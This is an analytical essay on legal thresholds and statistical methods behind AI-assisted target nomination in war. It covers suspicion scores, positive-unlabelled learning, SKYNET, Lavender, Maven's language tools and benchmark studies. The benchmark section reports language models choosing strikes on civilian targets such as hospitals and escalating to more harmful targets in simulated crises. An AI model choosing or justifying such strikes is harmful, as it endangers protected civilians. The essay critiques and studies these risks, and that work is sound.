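Geoffrey Corn, whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss summarise, borrows from American rules on police searches, which require more evidence for greater intrusions. He would accept reasonable suspicion for obvious enemy soldiers and equipment, but require probable cause for objects that normally have a civilian use. For a civilian who seems to be taking part in hostilities, he would require evidence making it more likely than not that the person is doing so. Away from active fighting, Corn asks for something close to "clear and convincing" proof.

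Adil Haque starts from the moral premise that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop a dangerous one. He argues that an attacker must at least reasonably believe that the target is lawful. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be substantial enough to support a belief. Beyond this minimum, the smaller the military disadvantage of sparing the person, the more certain the attacker must be. In one of his examples, a soldier sees three armed men who are not currently threatening anyone. The soldier may attack only if he is reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, but a reasonable belief is enough if they seem about to attack a much larger group of people.

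Schmitt and Schauss reject both a fixed threshold and Haque's use of moral philosophy. They compare what an attack is likely to gain with the harm it would do if the target turned out to be a protected person. Their formula multiplies each value by its probability, and for a single person it can be simplified. Let *p* be the probability that the identification is right. Let *A* be the value of the military effect that killing a real member would have, discounted for the chance that his death would not bring it about. Let *H* be the harm of killing a protected person by mistake. The chance that the weapon kills whoever is there appears on both sides and cancels out, so the attack passes if

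*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / (*H* + *A*).

If the gain from killing a commander were worth four times the harm of a mistaken killing, an attack would pass the test when the probability of correct identification was just above 20%. If killing a low-ranking fighter were worth only a quarter of that harm, the probability would have to exceed 80%. These values are invented. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, since nobody can measure the values precisely, but they accept that a valuable enough target may justify an attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification".

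This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Article 50(1). If an army may attack someone who is probably a civilian, because he would be a very valuable target if he were not, the presumption of civilian status means little. Haque's minimum threshold avoids that result. However, Schmitt and Schauss describe more accurately how states talk about the rule, since states have consistently refused to fix a threshold. The treaty text supports Haque's view, though no court or conference has settled the matter.

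The difference is large for a list of nominations. On the invented list that includes Adem, 15 of the 50 people belong to the group, so an officer who knew nothing else about Adem would have to put the chance that he belongs at 30%. Haque would forbid the attack, but the formula would allow it if the expected gain were more than about 2.3 times the harm of a mistake. The officer also cannot assume that Adem's suspicion score is a probability. A score of 80 out of 100 means an 80% chance of membership only if somebody has checked that four in five people with that score are members.

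### Watching and detaining

A service that wants only to watch Adem faces a different test. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. As Human Rights Watch explains, the UN committee that interprets the treaty requires any interference to be necessary in the circumstances and proportional to its aim. In practice, the service must be able to show that a law authorises this kind of surveillance, that it needs the surveillance because nothing less intrusive would do, and that the likely benefit is worth the intrusion.

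Surveillance can pass this test even when everyone agrees its subject is a civilian. Fighters bring Adem their phones, so listening to his calls might be justified for a time. A nomination can therefore be correct for surveillance but wrong for attack. Screening a whole population is harder to defend, because it intrudes on all 1,000 people in the town, not only the 50 the program nominates. The right to privacy still applies in war, but lawyers then interpret "arbitrary" in light of humanitarian law.

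Detention needs stronger grounds than surveillance. Article 9 of the same treaty prohibits arbitrary detention. In occupied territory, Article 78 of the Fourth Geneva Convention allows the occupying power to intern civilians for "imperative reasons of security", with a right of appeal. Article 5 of that convention, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Law of Non-International Armed Conflict*, covers people detained under "definite suspicion" of hostile activity. The occupier may cut off their communications where absolute military security requires it, but must treat them humanely and give them a fair trial if it prosecutes them. The rules are less clear in conflicts between a state and an armed group. The ICRC's online casebook notes a growing argument that humanitarian law itself permits a state to intern fighters in these conflicts.

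Human Rights Watch reports that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups" and has detained people merely for belonging to or identifying with banned groups. Such a detention may be unlawful, and it does not show that the detainee can lawfully be attacked. The danger of wrongly treating people as lawful targets grows if developers use such records as labels in training data.

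The law may also limit how a service gathers its data. Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids coercing protected people to obtain information from them. Andersin argues that forcing displaced Palestinians through facial-recognition checkpoints could breach this rule, if a face scan counts as information.

### Five people with links to the same group

Five more hypothetical men live in Adem's town. Surveillance could detect each man's connection to the armed group, so a program that searches for "affiliation" might correctly nominate all five. The table shows whether each man's status alone would allow an attack.

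| Person | ICRC's function test | Broader membership test |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Yes | Yes |
| Police officer | Only if his role includes combat | Only if he belongs to the armed group |
| Civil defence worker | No | No |
| Former member | No | No |
| Fighter's brother | No | No |

Any of the four civilians could still lose protection for as long as he took a direct part in hostilities.

An army may attack a fighter at any time, even when he is unarmed and at home, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. If his family is in the house, the separate rule of proportionality also requires the army to weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage.

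The police officer is not a fighter merely because he carries a gun, wears a uniform and takes orders from officials whom the group appointed. The ICRC treats stopping riots and looting as law enforcement, which is generally not part of the hostilities even when it involves deadly force. To classify him as a fighter, an analyst would need evidence that the group has made his unit part of its fighting forces or that he has a second role in the armed wing. According to Andersin, the reported loosening of Lavender's definition of a "Hamas operative" led to police and civil defence workers being marked as members.

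The civil defence worker pulls people out of collapsed buildings and is paid by a ministry that the group runs. His salary does not make him a member of an armed group under either test, since even the broader one covers only members of the fighting organisation and not everyone on a government payroll. Additional Protocol I also gives civil defence organisations special protection.

The former member fought for three years and then opened a bakery. He regained full protection from attack when he returned to civilian life, though a court may still try him for earlier crimes. Even if the group could call him back, the ICRC would treat him as a civilian until the group did so. His status depends on when he left, but his old calls and photographs will look as incriminating as before. An attacker may suspect that he is only resting between operations, as part of what the Israeli court called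 a "chain of hostilities". Without evidence of a continuing role, that suspicion leaves his status in doubt, and Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat him as a civilian in case of doubt.

The last man is the fighter's brother, who shares his phone. The ICRC expressly rules out family ties as a basis for membership, and Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person. The call records include both men's calls, so the brother may acquire the fighter's suspicion score without having done anything. Even if the system identifies the fighter correctly, the brother may be carrying the phone when an alert reports that the target has come home. If the brother used the phone to report an army patrol's position for an ambush, he would be taking a direct part in hostilities and would lose protection while he did it. The location signal would not distinguish that call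 from an ordinary one.

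## How contacts and behaviour are turned into a suspicion score

Phone companies record which numbers called each other, when, and through which mast, but not who belongs to an armed group. A targeting program can therefore estimate someone's role only from their resemblance to known members. It can follow links outward from those members or search for strangers whose habits match theirs.

### Following contacts outward

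Association analysis treats closeness to a known member as a sign of membership. If everyone has 100 contacts, a fighter has 100 people one step away, up to 10,000 two steps away (100 × 100) and up to a million three steps away. The real totals are lower because people share contacts, but they still grow fast. In Adem's town of 1,000 people, two steps from a single fighter could include every resident, so a rule that flagged everyone within that distance would be useless.

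Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) used this kind of distance as one sign among several. In slides that The Intercept published in 2015 as *SKYNET*, they proposed looking for travellers on certain routes in Pakistan who were also "one or two hops" from a suspect or from a phone already under surveillance. In the slides' follow-up routine, an analyst finds the places where suspicious phones regularly meet, collects the other phones present at those times, looks for shared contacts and handsets, and then repeats the procedure with the phones just found. If Adem is included by mistake in the first round, his customers may therefore be included in the second.

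Counting links is more informative than measuring distance, but someone has to decide what to count. Take three men from the town, with invented numbers:

| Person | Contacts | Contacts who are fighters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adem | 400 | 15 | 4% |
| A fighter | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| The fighter's brother | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Adem is the most suspicious of the three if the score counts the fighters each person talks to. If it instead uses the share of each person's contacts who are fighters, the brother, who knows few people, ranks first, and Adem is close to the 2% expected of a resident with randomly chosen contacts. A cautious commander whose only contact in the group is one courier would score very low on the count.

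Some civilians resemble members because of their family ties or work, which a better formula won't change. Relatives call fighters often and sleep at the same addresses. A surgeon gets calls from fighters' phones on nights of heavy fighting, and an ambulance driver's phone is located at the site of an attack soon afterwards. Journalists cultivate the group's spokesmen and travel to meet its leaders. Where the group also governs, a municipal engineer or police clerk works with and for its members. Abraham's sources said that Lavender wrongly flagged some police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communications looked like those of known operatives. An analyst who knows that a man is a surgeon can discount his calls. Software can do so only if his occupation is in the data and the developers have made it count in his favour.

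### Turning habits into a number

The second method starts with features, which are measurable facts about a person or a phone. The Unit 8200 commander's book on building a "target machine" gives as examples sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing addresses often. He envisaged hundreds or thousands of features, with people choosing them at first and the machine choosing them later. The NSA's list for Pakistan included swapping SIM cards, switching the phone off frequently, receiving calls without making any, taking overnight trips, and visiting airports.

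A simple calculation shows how features become a score. Suppose a town has 20 fighters and 980 other residents, and 40% of the fighters and 10% of the others change phones every few months. That makes 8 fighters and 98 others, so someone with the habit has a 7.5% chance of being a fighter, compared with 2% for a resident picked at random. Suppose the same percentages of each group also change address often. If the two habits are unrelated within each group, about 3 fighters and 10 others have both, and someone with both has about a 25% chance of being a fighter. A program that combines hundreds of such clues can give some people very high scores.

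The calculation goes wrong when clues are related. For example, a family whose building is bombed can lose its phones and its address at once. If everyone who shows the first clue also shows the second for this reason, the second adds no information and the chance stays at 7.5%, but a program that treats the clues as independent would still report 25%. More sophisticated methods can learn such connections if the training data contain them.

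War can also change what a behaviour indicates. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone to leave northern Gaza, where, according to Human Rights Watch, more than a million people lived. A change of address, which might have been a mild sign of evasion in September, was a month later a sign that someone had obeyed the Israeli army. No public source establishes whether Lavender used changes of address as a feature or whether its developers removed it. Any model trained on peacetime behaviour would need to be revised quickly to account for such changes.

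### Learning from known members alone

Developers find out which features matter by training a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, on examples. Training an ordinary classifier requires examples of both classes. An intelligence service has files on known members, but it seldom has a comparable list of people it has investigated and cleared. Everyone else's status is unknown, and some of them are members.

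Training on such data is called positive-unlabelled learning. The ranking system Col. Yoav described in a 2023 lecture fits this description. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, the system starts from a list of people "previously incriminated" and does in seconds what once took hundreds of investigators weeks. Yoav said that Unit 8200's AI tools had helped produce 200 new targets during the 2021 operation.

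The method rests on a short piece of mathematics, which Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, were the first to publish. Let *x* stand for a person's features, and call someone "labelled" if he is on the list of known members. Developers train the classifier to separate the people on the list from everyone else, so its output estimates the chance that someone with features *x* is on the list. Since only members can be on it, that chance is the chance of being a member multiplied by the chance that a member with those features has been labelled:

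P(labelled | *x*) = P(member | *x*) × P(labelled | member, *x*)

Elkan and Noto then assume that the known members are a random sample of all members. The last term is then the same number, *c*, for every kind of member, which gives

P(labelled | *x*) = *c* × P(member | *x*).

The classifier is trained on the false assumption that everyone off the list is an outsider. It still ranks people in the right order, because its output is the probability of membership multiplied by a constant, *c*. Dividing the output by *c* gives that probability. If the service knows 5 of the 20 fighters in Adem's town, *c* is 0.25. An output of 0.10 for people with Adem's features would then mean a 40% chance that such a person is a fighter.

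In practice the service does not know that there are 20. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that working out the total requires assumptions beyond the data, since few labels could mean that there are few members or that the service has found only a few of them. Elkan and Noto estimate *c* as the classifier's average output for known members kept out of training. In a test on artificial data, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.193, against a true value of 0.2.

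Their estimate assumes that only members have the features of known members, but relatives, medics and repairmen have them too. Suppose that only half the people with features like those of the known fighters are fighters. The average output for known fighters is then 0.125 instead of 0.25, and dividing Adem's 0.10 by 0.125 gives 80%, twice the correct 40%. So the more closely civilians resemble members, the more this method exaggerates everyone's probability of being a member.

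An army could instead take the total number of members from other intelligence, such as the Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. The number of people the program then identified would partly reflect that estimate, so it couldn't be used to confirm it. Bekker and Davis also note that if the known members are a random sample, developers can estimate recall (the share of all members the program finds) by checking how many of the known members it finds, but they can't estimate precision (the share of nominated people who are members) without knowing or assuming the total. This makes the share of nominated people who are outsiders, which matters most for an attack, harder to measure than the share of members the program misses.

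### Known commanders and unknown recruits

Intelligence services don't find members at random. They put their effort into leaders, and they find people who talk carelessly more easily than people who don't. In machine learning generally, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, observe that labelled examples may be those that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, say that the random-sample assumption is "seldom met in practice". They replace the constant *c* with a function *e*(*x*), the chance that a member with features *x* is on the list:

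P(labelled | *x*) = *e*(*x*) × P(member | *x*).

The ranking of the scores is no longer reliable. In the example below, which uses invented figures, an intelligence service has tracked commanders for years and now wants to find recruits.

| Type of phone record | Chance of membership | Share of such members already known | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of a commander | 60% | 80% | 0.48 |
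| Typical of a senior civil official | 10% | 80% | 0.08 |
| Typical of a recruit | 60% | 5% | 0.03 |

Someone with a phone record like a recruit's is six times as likely to be a member as someone with a record like an official's, but officials get higher scores. Officials make many calls and give instructions to drivers and assistants, so they resemble the kind of member the service is good at finding. If the operators lower the threshold to reach recruits, they will nominate officials first.

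Something like this may have happened with Lavender. The officers said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so its list of known members was probably weighted towards senior ones. Biased sampling would explain why Lavender reportedly flagged police and civil defence workers when the army broadened its definition of an operative. Faults in the training list would also explain it, and there is more direct testimony for them. Outsiders can't tell the two causes apart without seeing the list.

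Statisticians have ways to correct for biased lists. If a service identifies one recruit in 20, developers can count each known recruit as 20 people during training. This requires a good estimate of *e*(*x*), the chance that a given recruit is identified, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *PUe* that errors do the most harm when the estimate is close to zero. A service that wrongly put the chance at one in 100 would count each known recruit as 100 people, magnifying any peculiarities of the few it had caught. In their experiments with deliberately biased labels, the correction raised one standard method's accuracy from 88% to 92% on images of handwritten digits, and from 69.2% to 69.4% on data about Alzheimer's disease, a harder problem.

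Kumagai and colleagues attach to each labelled example a rating of how likely it is to be a true positive, which avoids having to estimate *e*(*x*) separately. The ratings must rank the examples correctly but need not be accurate probabilities. Intelligence analysts often grade their confidence, so the approach might suit them. But if they are more confident about commanders only because they have more information on them, the ratings will reintroduce the old bias.

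All these corrections also need some examples of every kind of member. If a service has never identified a recruit who behaves in a certain way, its list contains no one like that to weight.

### Who went onto the training list

Positive-unlabelled learning assumes that everyone on the list is a member. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that this was untrue. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and that its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

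Putting a rescue worker on the training list can raise his colleagues' suspicion scores. Rescue workers have distinctive phone records, with shifts, a common dispatcher and bursts of calls after each explosion. A classifier can learn this pattern from a modest number of examples and then flag others in the service who share it. The source made a similar point about civilians in general, saying that training on the communications of the ministry's employees made the program more likely to select people with a civilian profile, whatever one thought of the employees themselves.

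Testing may not reveal the mistake. If the people who check the results use the same loose definition as the people who made the list, they will count each rescue worker as a correct identification. Abraham reports that the sample check behind Lavender's 90 per cent figure measured "affiliation with Hamas", a category that could include a large part of Gaza's public workforce. Elsewhere, the same article describes the remaining 10 per cent as people outside the military wing. Those are different standards, and the published account does not make clear which one the checkers used.

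The IDF describes Lavender as a database. It says the database draws on sources that analysts have already assessed and categorised, and that staff regularly update and verify the data. The IDF does not address the claim about civil defence workers in its statement. Even if its description is accurate, an analyst who wrongly recorded a ministry employee as an operative would have put an error in the database that others could retrieve.

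After the 2021 fighting in Gaza, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reported that Israel had not kept records of the candidate targets its analysts rejected. Its software therefore had examples of what analysts considered a target but none of what they had ruled out.

Those rejected cases would have been unusually valuable for training. Most residents of a town look nothing like fighters, so a classifier learns little from another schoolteacher. It learns much more from Adem, if an analyst has reviewed his file, seen the repair shop and rejected him. Keeping that decision would give the classifier an example of a civilian who talks to many fighters. If the decision is discarded, Adem stays unlabelled and the program may nominate him again next month, perhaps to a busier analyst. Rejected candidates are a biased sample, because all of them had already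 aroused suspicion, but labels for such people help the classifier most. The IDF's statement does not mention whether the military now keeps these cases.

Labels and models can also change faster than anyone checks them. Yoav said that his unit updated its system about 150 times during the 11-day operation in 2021, which is roughly one update every two hours. Some of those updates may have been improvements made in response to errors, but a sample check establishes the accuracy only of the version that produced the sample.

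### SKYNET and the journalist

The NSA's *SKYNET*, a set of 20 slides dated 5 June 2012, is the best public record of how an agency built such a score. It describes an experiment in finding couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders among some 55 million phone identifiers in Pakistan. The analysts chose to look for "different people using phones in similar ways" rather than follow chains of contacts. They measured 80 features of each phone's calls and movements.

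The developers began with seven known examples of couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. Their first detector averaged the couriers' features and ranked other phones by closeness to that average. It performed poorly when they tested it against ordinary phones that had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan. They then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each a series of questions about the features, and scores a phone by how many trees classify it as a courier's. For comparison they used 100,000 randomly chosen phones and assumed that none belonged to a target. That assumption does little harm because couriers are so rare, but having so few known examples was a much bigger problem.

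To get more examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The measured false-alarm rate fell, but some of the improvement may come from how they chose the examples. They picked them partly for their unusual journeys and then scored phones partly on their journeys, which made the test easier. Some of these numbers may also not belong to couriers, since a report about couriers can include the number of a courier's cousin or of someone the report's writer has ruled out.

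Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the method in a February 2016 article on the technology site Ars Technica that called the results scientifically unsound. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) repeated his most quoted objection, that the NSA's assessment would be worthless if it had tested the model on the records used to train it. His objection was conditional, and the slides show that the analysts avoided this mistake in their main experiment. They held out each of the seven pairs in turn and tried to find it with a model trained on the rest.

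His other objection is stronger. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative. With seven examples, detecting one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by 14 percentage points. The seven pairs may also belong to fewer than seven people. If one courier used two of them, the model had already been trained on his habits when the analysts tested it on the "new" pair.

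In the slides, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. One slide gives his photograph and a terrorist watch-list number, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera". When The Intercept (2015) revealed this, Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. The NSA declined to explain the label or answer questions about SKYNET.

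Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his recorded messages. Peter Bergen, a writer on al-Qaeda who had known Zaidan for over a decade, called him a first-class journalist and said that if contact alone were the standard, any reporter who had spent time with the group would be suspect. Papers from bin Laden's house support Bergen's description. In them, bin Laden discusses Zaidan as a journalist, says his deputies should collect Zaidan's questions for a documentary, and worries that someone might put a tracking device in reporters' belongings.

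As The Intercept pointed out, Zaidan's watch-list number suggests that the US government already had a file on him, so SKYNET did not discover him. Ars Technica called him the program's highest-rated target, but the slide ranks him first only among travellers to those two cities. NSA analysts presented this journalist's resemblance to a courier as an example of what their method could find. They relied on an earlier label, for which the presentation offers no evidence. If the label was wrong, the score made it look better supported than it was.

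Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, which the analysts took to mean that they were "on the right track". This is far more than chance would produce, so the program was detecting something. But the comparison measures only agreement with earlier suspicions, including any mistaken ones, and does not explain the other 479 phones. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list also included officers of Pakistan's spy agency, who may well travel and handle phones as couriers do.

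A service hunting for bin Laden had an obvious reason to track Zaidan's movements, whether or not he belonged to al-Qaeda. That would be an argument for surveillance, but not for calling him a member. Even the argument for surveillance is contested, and the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected that treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism chills reporting. Nothing in the slides connects a SKYNET score to a drone strike. Ars Technica suggested that the program might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people who were later killed, a claim that SC Magazine thought improbable. The NSA's other presentation has a human analyst assess and prioritise the travel reports, but it does not record how often analysts dismissed one.

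Phone data can lead to the right person. The Intercept notes that the CIA used calling patterns to follow an al-Qaeda courier to bin Laden's hiding place. Investigators were pursuing a particular man and had time to see where he went.

### From the phone to the person

SKYNET scored phones, and an analyst had to identify their owners. The slide about Zaidan has "PROB" in front of his name, apparently for "probably". Every nomination based on phone data depends on linking a phone to a person, and that link can be wrong even when the classifier works perfectly.

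Phone records can include a number tied to an account, a code for the SIM card and another for the handset. Software can link these identifiers and follow a handset from one SIM to the next, but none of them shows who is using the phone. A source critical of Lavender told Abraham that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war, lose them, or give them to a friend or a wife, so no automatic link between number and person can be fully reliable.

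Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged people who were using a phone that had once belonged to a Hamas operative. The system attributes the old owner's contacts and movements to the new user, and so gives him the old owner's score. An intelligence service can reduce these errors by discarding old data when a phone seems to change hands, but it would first have to detect the change, and an operative trying to hide would produce much the same signs. A related error occurs when the system merges the records of a resident and an operative who have the same name and nickname.

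The other kind of error occurs when the score correctly identifies a fighter but someone else now has his phone. B., the senior officer whom Abraham interviewed, said most of Lavender's mistakes arose this way. He said a target would give his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", who was then bombed at home with his family. B. said this happened often but gave no count. Errors of this type may also be easier to notice than others, since a fighter who is supposed to be dead can turn up on another line. No such signal would reveal that the army had wrongly classified a rescue worker as a fighter. B.'s account is therefore good evidence that phone errors were common, but weaker evidence that they outnumbered all other errors.

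The remedy here is recent evidence of who has the phone, such as a recognised voice or a sighting. The officers described listening for whether the voice was male, a check that the son and the brother would both pass. Better training data would not help, because the classifier has made no mistake.

Uncertainty also accumulates with each step. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a phone's owner is a fighter, a 95% chance that the service has identified the owner correctly, and a 90% chance that he is carrying the phone tonight. If these are independent, the chance that the person at the phone's location is the fighter the service has in mind is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77%. An officer who sees only the first figure would think the case was much stronger than it is.

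Adem's trade exposes him to all of these errors. Fighters' phones lie on his bench for days. He tests them with his own SIM card and sells the ones nobody collects. An alert on one of those phones would lead to his shop or, after a sale, to the buyer's home.

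## What language models do in target nomination

A score built from call records leaves out what people said. If the intelligence service also records Adem's calls, it may have dozens in which fighters ask when their screens will be ready, and these would explain his contacts better than any formula could. But the service may not have enough staff to listen to every call. A large language model, a program that learns from a great deal of text to generate its own, can search the transcripts and write about them.

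An analyst could ask such a model in plain language whether Adem has ever discussed an attack, instead of guessing at keywords. The model could also condense a file of several hundred pages into one page, or go through months of sightings and report that Adem's van visits the same farm every Thursday. It could even draft the case for making him a target. It might do all this alongside a classifier, whose suspicion score would be one more fact in the file.

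### Maven's language tools

The Maven Smart System has tools for much of this work. According to CSIS, users of Maven Threads upload documents and run analyses on them, and Agent Studio provides assistants that use the organisation's information. Maven Logic lets people who can't program build, test and release functions that run on a language model. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. He said they can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections.

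None of these descriptions includes writing a case against a named person, though a user could presumably build a Logic function to do this. An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. There is no comparable public figure for how often the models' text is correct.

Accounts of what Anthropic's Claude model did in the 2026 war with Iran seem to conflict. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven, which included Claude, helped to find and prioritise targets in real time. The Decoder, citing the same newspaper, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that does not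 directly recommend targets, but helps to coordinate Maven's other models and makes them simpler for operators to use.

The accounts are compatible if "the system" that suggested targets was Maven as a whole. Defense One's description is plausible, since Maven combined data and assessed strike damage before it had a language model. But even a language model that serves only as an interface can affect who or what gets nominated. If an analyst asks which buildings near a base are military and reads only the answer, the model's wording determines which records the analyst opens next.

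Maven no longer uses Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had moved all Maven work to other models months earlier, after a contract dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok much faster. Neither remark is about accuracy. Two models can give different answers about the same file, so a unit that had tested Claude on its own work would need to repeat the tests on the replacements.

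### A model trained on intercepted speech

In March 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was building its own language model. The fullest account is +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, and one said the unit had trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. The *Guardian* story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, describes this material as phone conversations and text messages. According to the Jerusalem Post, it included Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic.

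The unit wanted private conversations because existing models could process formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, which people seldom write down online. A source described calls with no intelligence value, such as one telling someone to come outside the school, as "gold" for training.

The sources said the model's main benefit would be to "answer questions" about particular people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said an officer could ask such a tool whether two people had ever met, or whether someone had committed a particular act. The second question is riskier because deciding that someone committed an act usually requires inference from incomplete evidence, whereas a meeting may leave records that the model can retrieve. Goshen warned that the answers often make no sense.

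Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a 2024 lecture that the team had at first imagined AI agents that would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and "predict who the next terrorist will be". His remark does not show that the model can do this. The unit was still training the model in late 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

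+972 Magazine has firmer evidence about smaller language models that the army already uses, mainly in the West Bank. These transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and sort them. Two sources said the army uses them to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another described a model that looks for words suggesting "troublemaking". Commanders who know no Arabic can now read the translations and pick suspects without going through the unit's language centres. This saves time but removes a linguist who might have recognised that an apparent threat was a joke or a figure of speech.

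Several sources worried less about the models' accuracy than about how many arrests the models made possible. A vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which is imprisonment without charge or trial. "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month," one source said. Under such a policy, a more accurate model could increase the number of unjustified detentions, because it would find more of the people who had said something angry. The IDF declined to answer specific questions and said professionals oversee a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible.

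### Errors that come with generated text

A classifier can give the facts in a file the wrong weight, but a language model can also invent facts. It might write that Adem met a courier at the farm on 3 May when no record places either man there. Developers call this hallucination, and even a low rate can affect many people. If each summary contains 20 factual statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Roughly 180 of every 1,000 people would then have at least one false statement in their summary. Developers can make the model link each statement to a source, but someone still has to read the source, because the model may link to a real record that does not support the statement.

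Checking a summary's claims against their sources will not reveal what it omits. A summary might correctly state that "Adem is in regular contact with 15 known fighters" but leave out his 385 contacts who are not fighters. An analyst could verify every sentence and still come away with a false picture. The omission may result from the analyst's own request, because a list of incriminating facts is a correct response to a request for evidence that Adem belongs to the group.

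The answer can also depend on the wording of the question. A fixed classifier normally gives the same record the same score every time. A language model may describe Adem as a technician for the group if an analyst asks who maintains its phones, and as a shopkeeper if the analyst asks how he earns a living. Many models also generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce two different answers. An analyst who is already suspicious may, in good faith, keep rephrasing the question until an answer confirms the suspicion.

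Finally, a model can write a fluent case from weak evidence. An officer can see that a 30% chance of membership is low. But if the model uses the same records to write that Adem "provides communications support to fighters across the district", the claim sounds like the result of an investigation, and reviewers may trust it more than the number.

Asking the software for an explanation does not necessarily help. Wood and colleagues report that users of MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, can ask in plain language for clarification of its outputs. But a language model that explains a classifier's score may not have access to the calculation behind it. If the classifier flagged Adem for swapping SIM cards, the model might cite his calls to fighters instead, and the analyst would then check the wrong evidence. If the model was also given the score, its written case isn't independent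 support for the nomination, and an officer who reads both may count the same evidence twice.

### Benchmarks on targeting decisions

Researchers have begun to measure how language models choose targets in invented or historical conflicts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) reports the results of 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models. In each crisis, one model controlled all six fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of these actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

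| Result | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Average civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Strikes on civilian targets were a small share of all actions, since six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation. But the low rate is not reassuring, because any deliberate attack on a hospital that is serving only as a hospital is unlawful. The difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant, but the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini was not. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Gemini chose a civilian target in only 5 of its 30 simulations, so a buyer who tried it a few times could easily have missed the problem.

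Drinkall also gave each type of dual-use and civilian target a fixed number of expected civilian casualties, based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because the numbers were fixed, the rise means that the models moved towards more harmful types of target as the crisis went on, which a single-question test would not detect.

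Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged violence, because half of the available actions were strikes. He did not test how rewording the prompts would change the results, and he had no human players for comparison. All three models are now old.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Each model played a commander and wrote a plan, which three language models graded against checklists written by experts in military law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the situations where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5%. Most violations occurred because the model failed to identify that a legal limit applied.

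Small differences between the leading models mean little, because individual grading models matched human experts' judgments 85% to 93% of the time on a sample of 27 cases, and all three graders were also among the models tested. The gap between large and small models is too wide for grading errors to explain, and it matters for any army that wants to run a model on a portable computer at the front.

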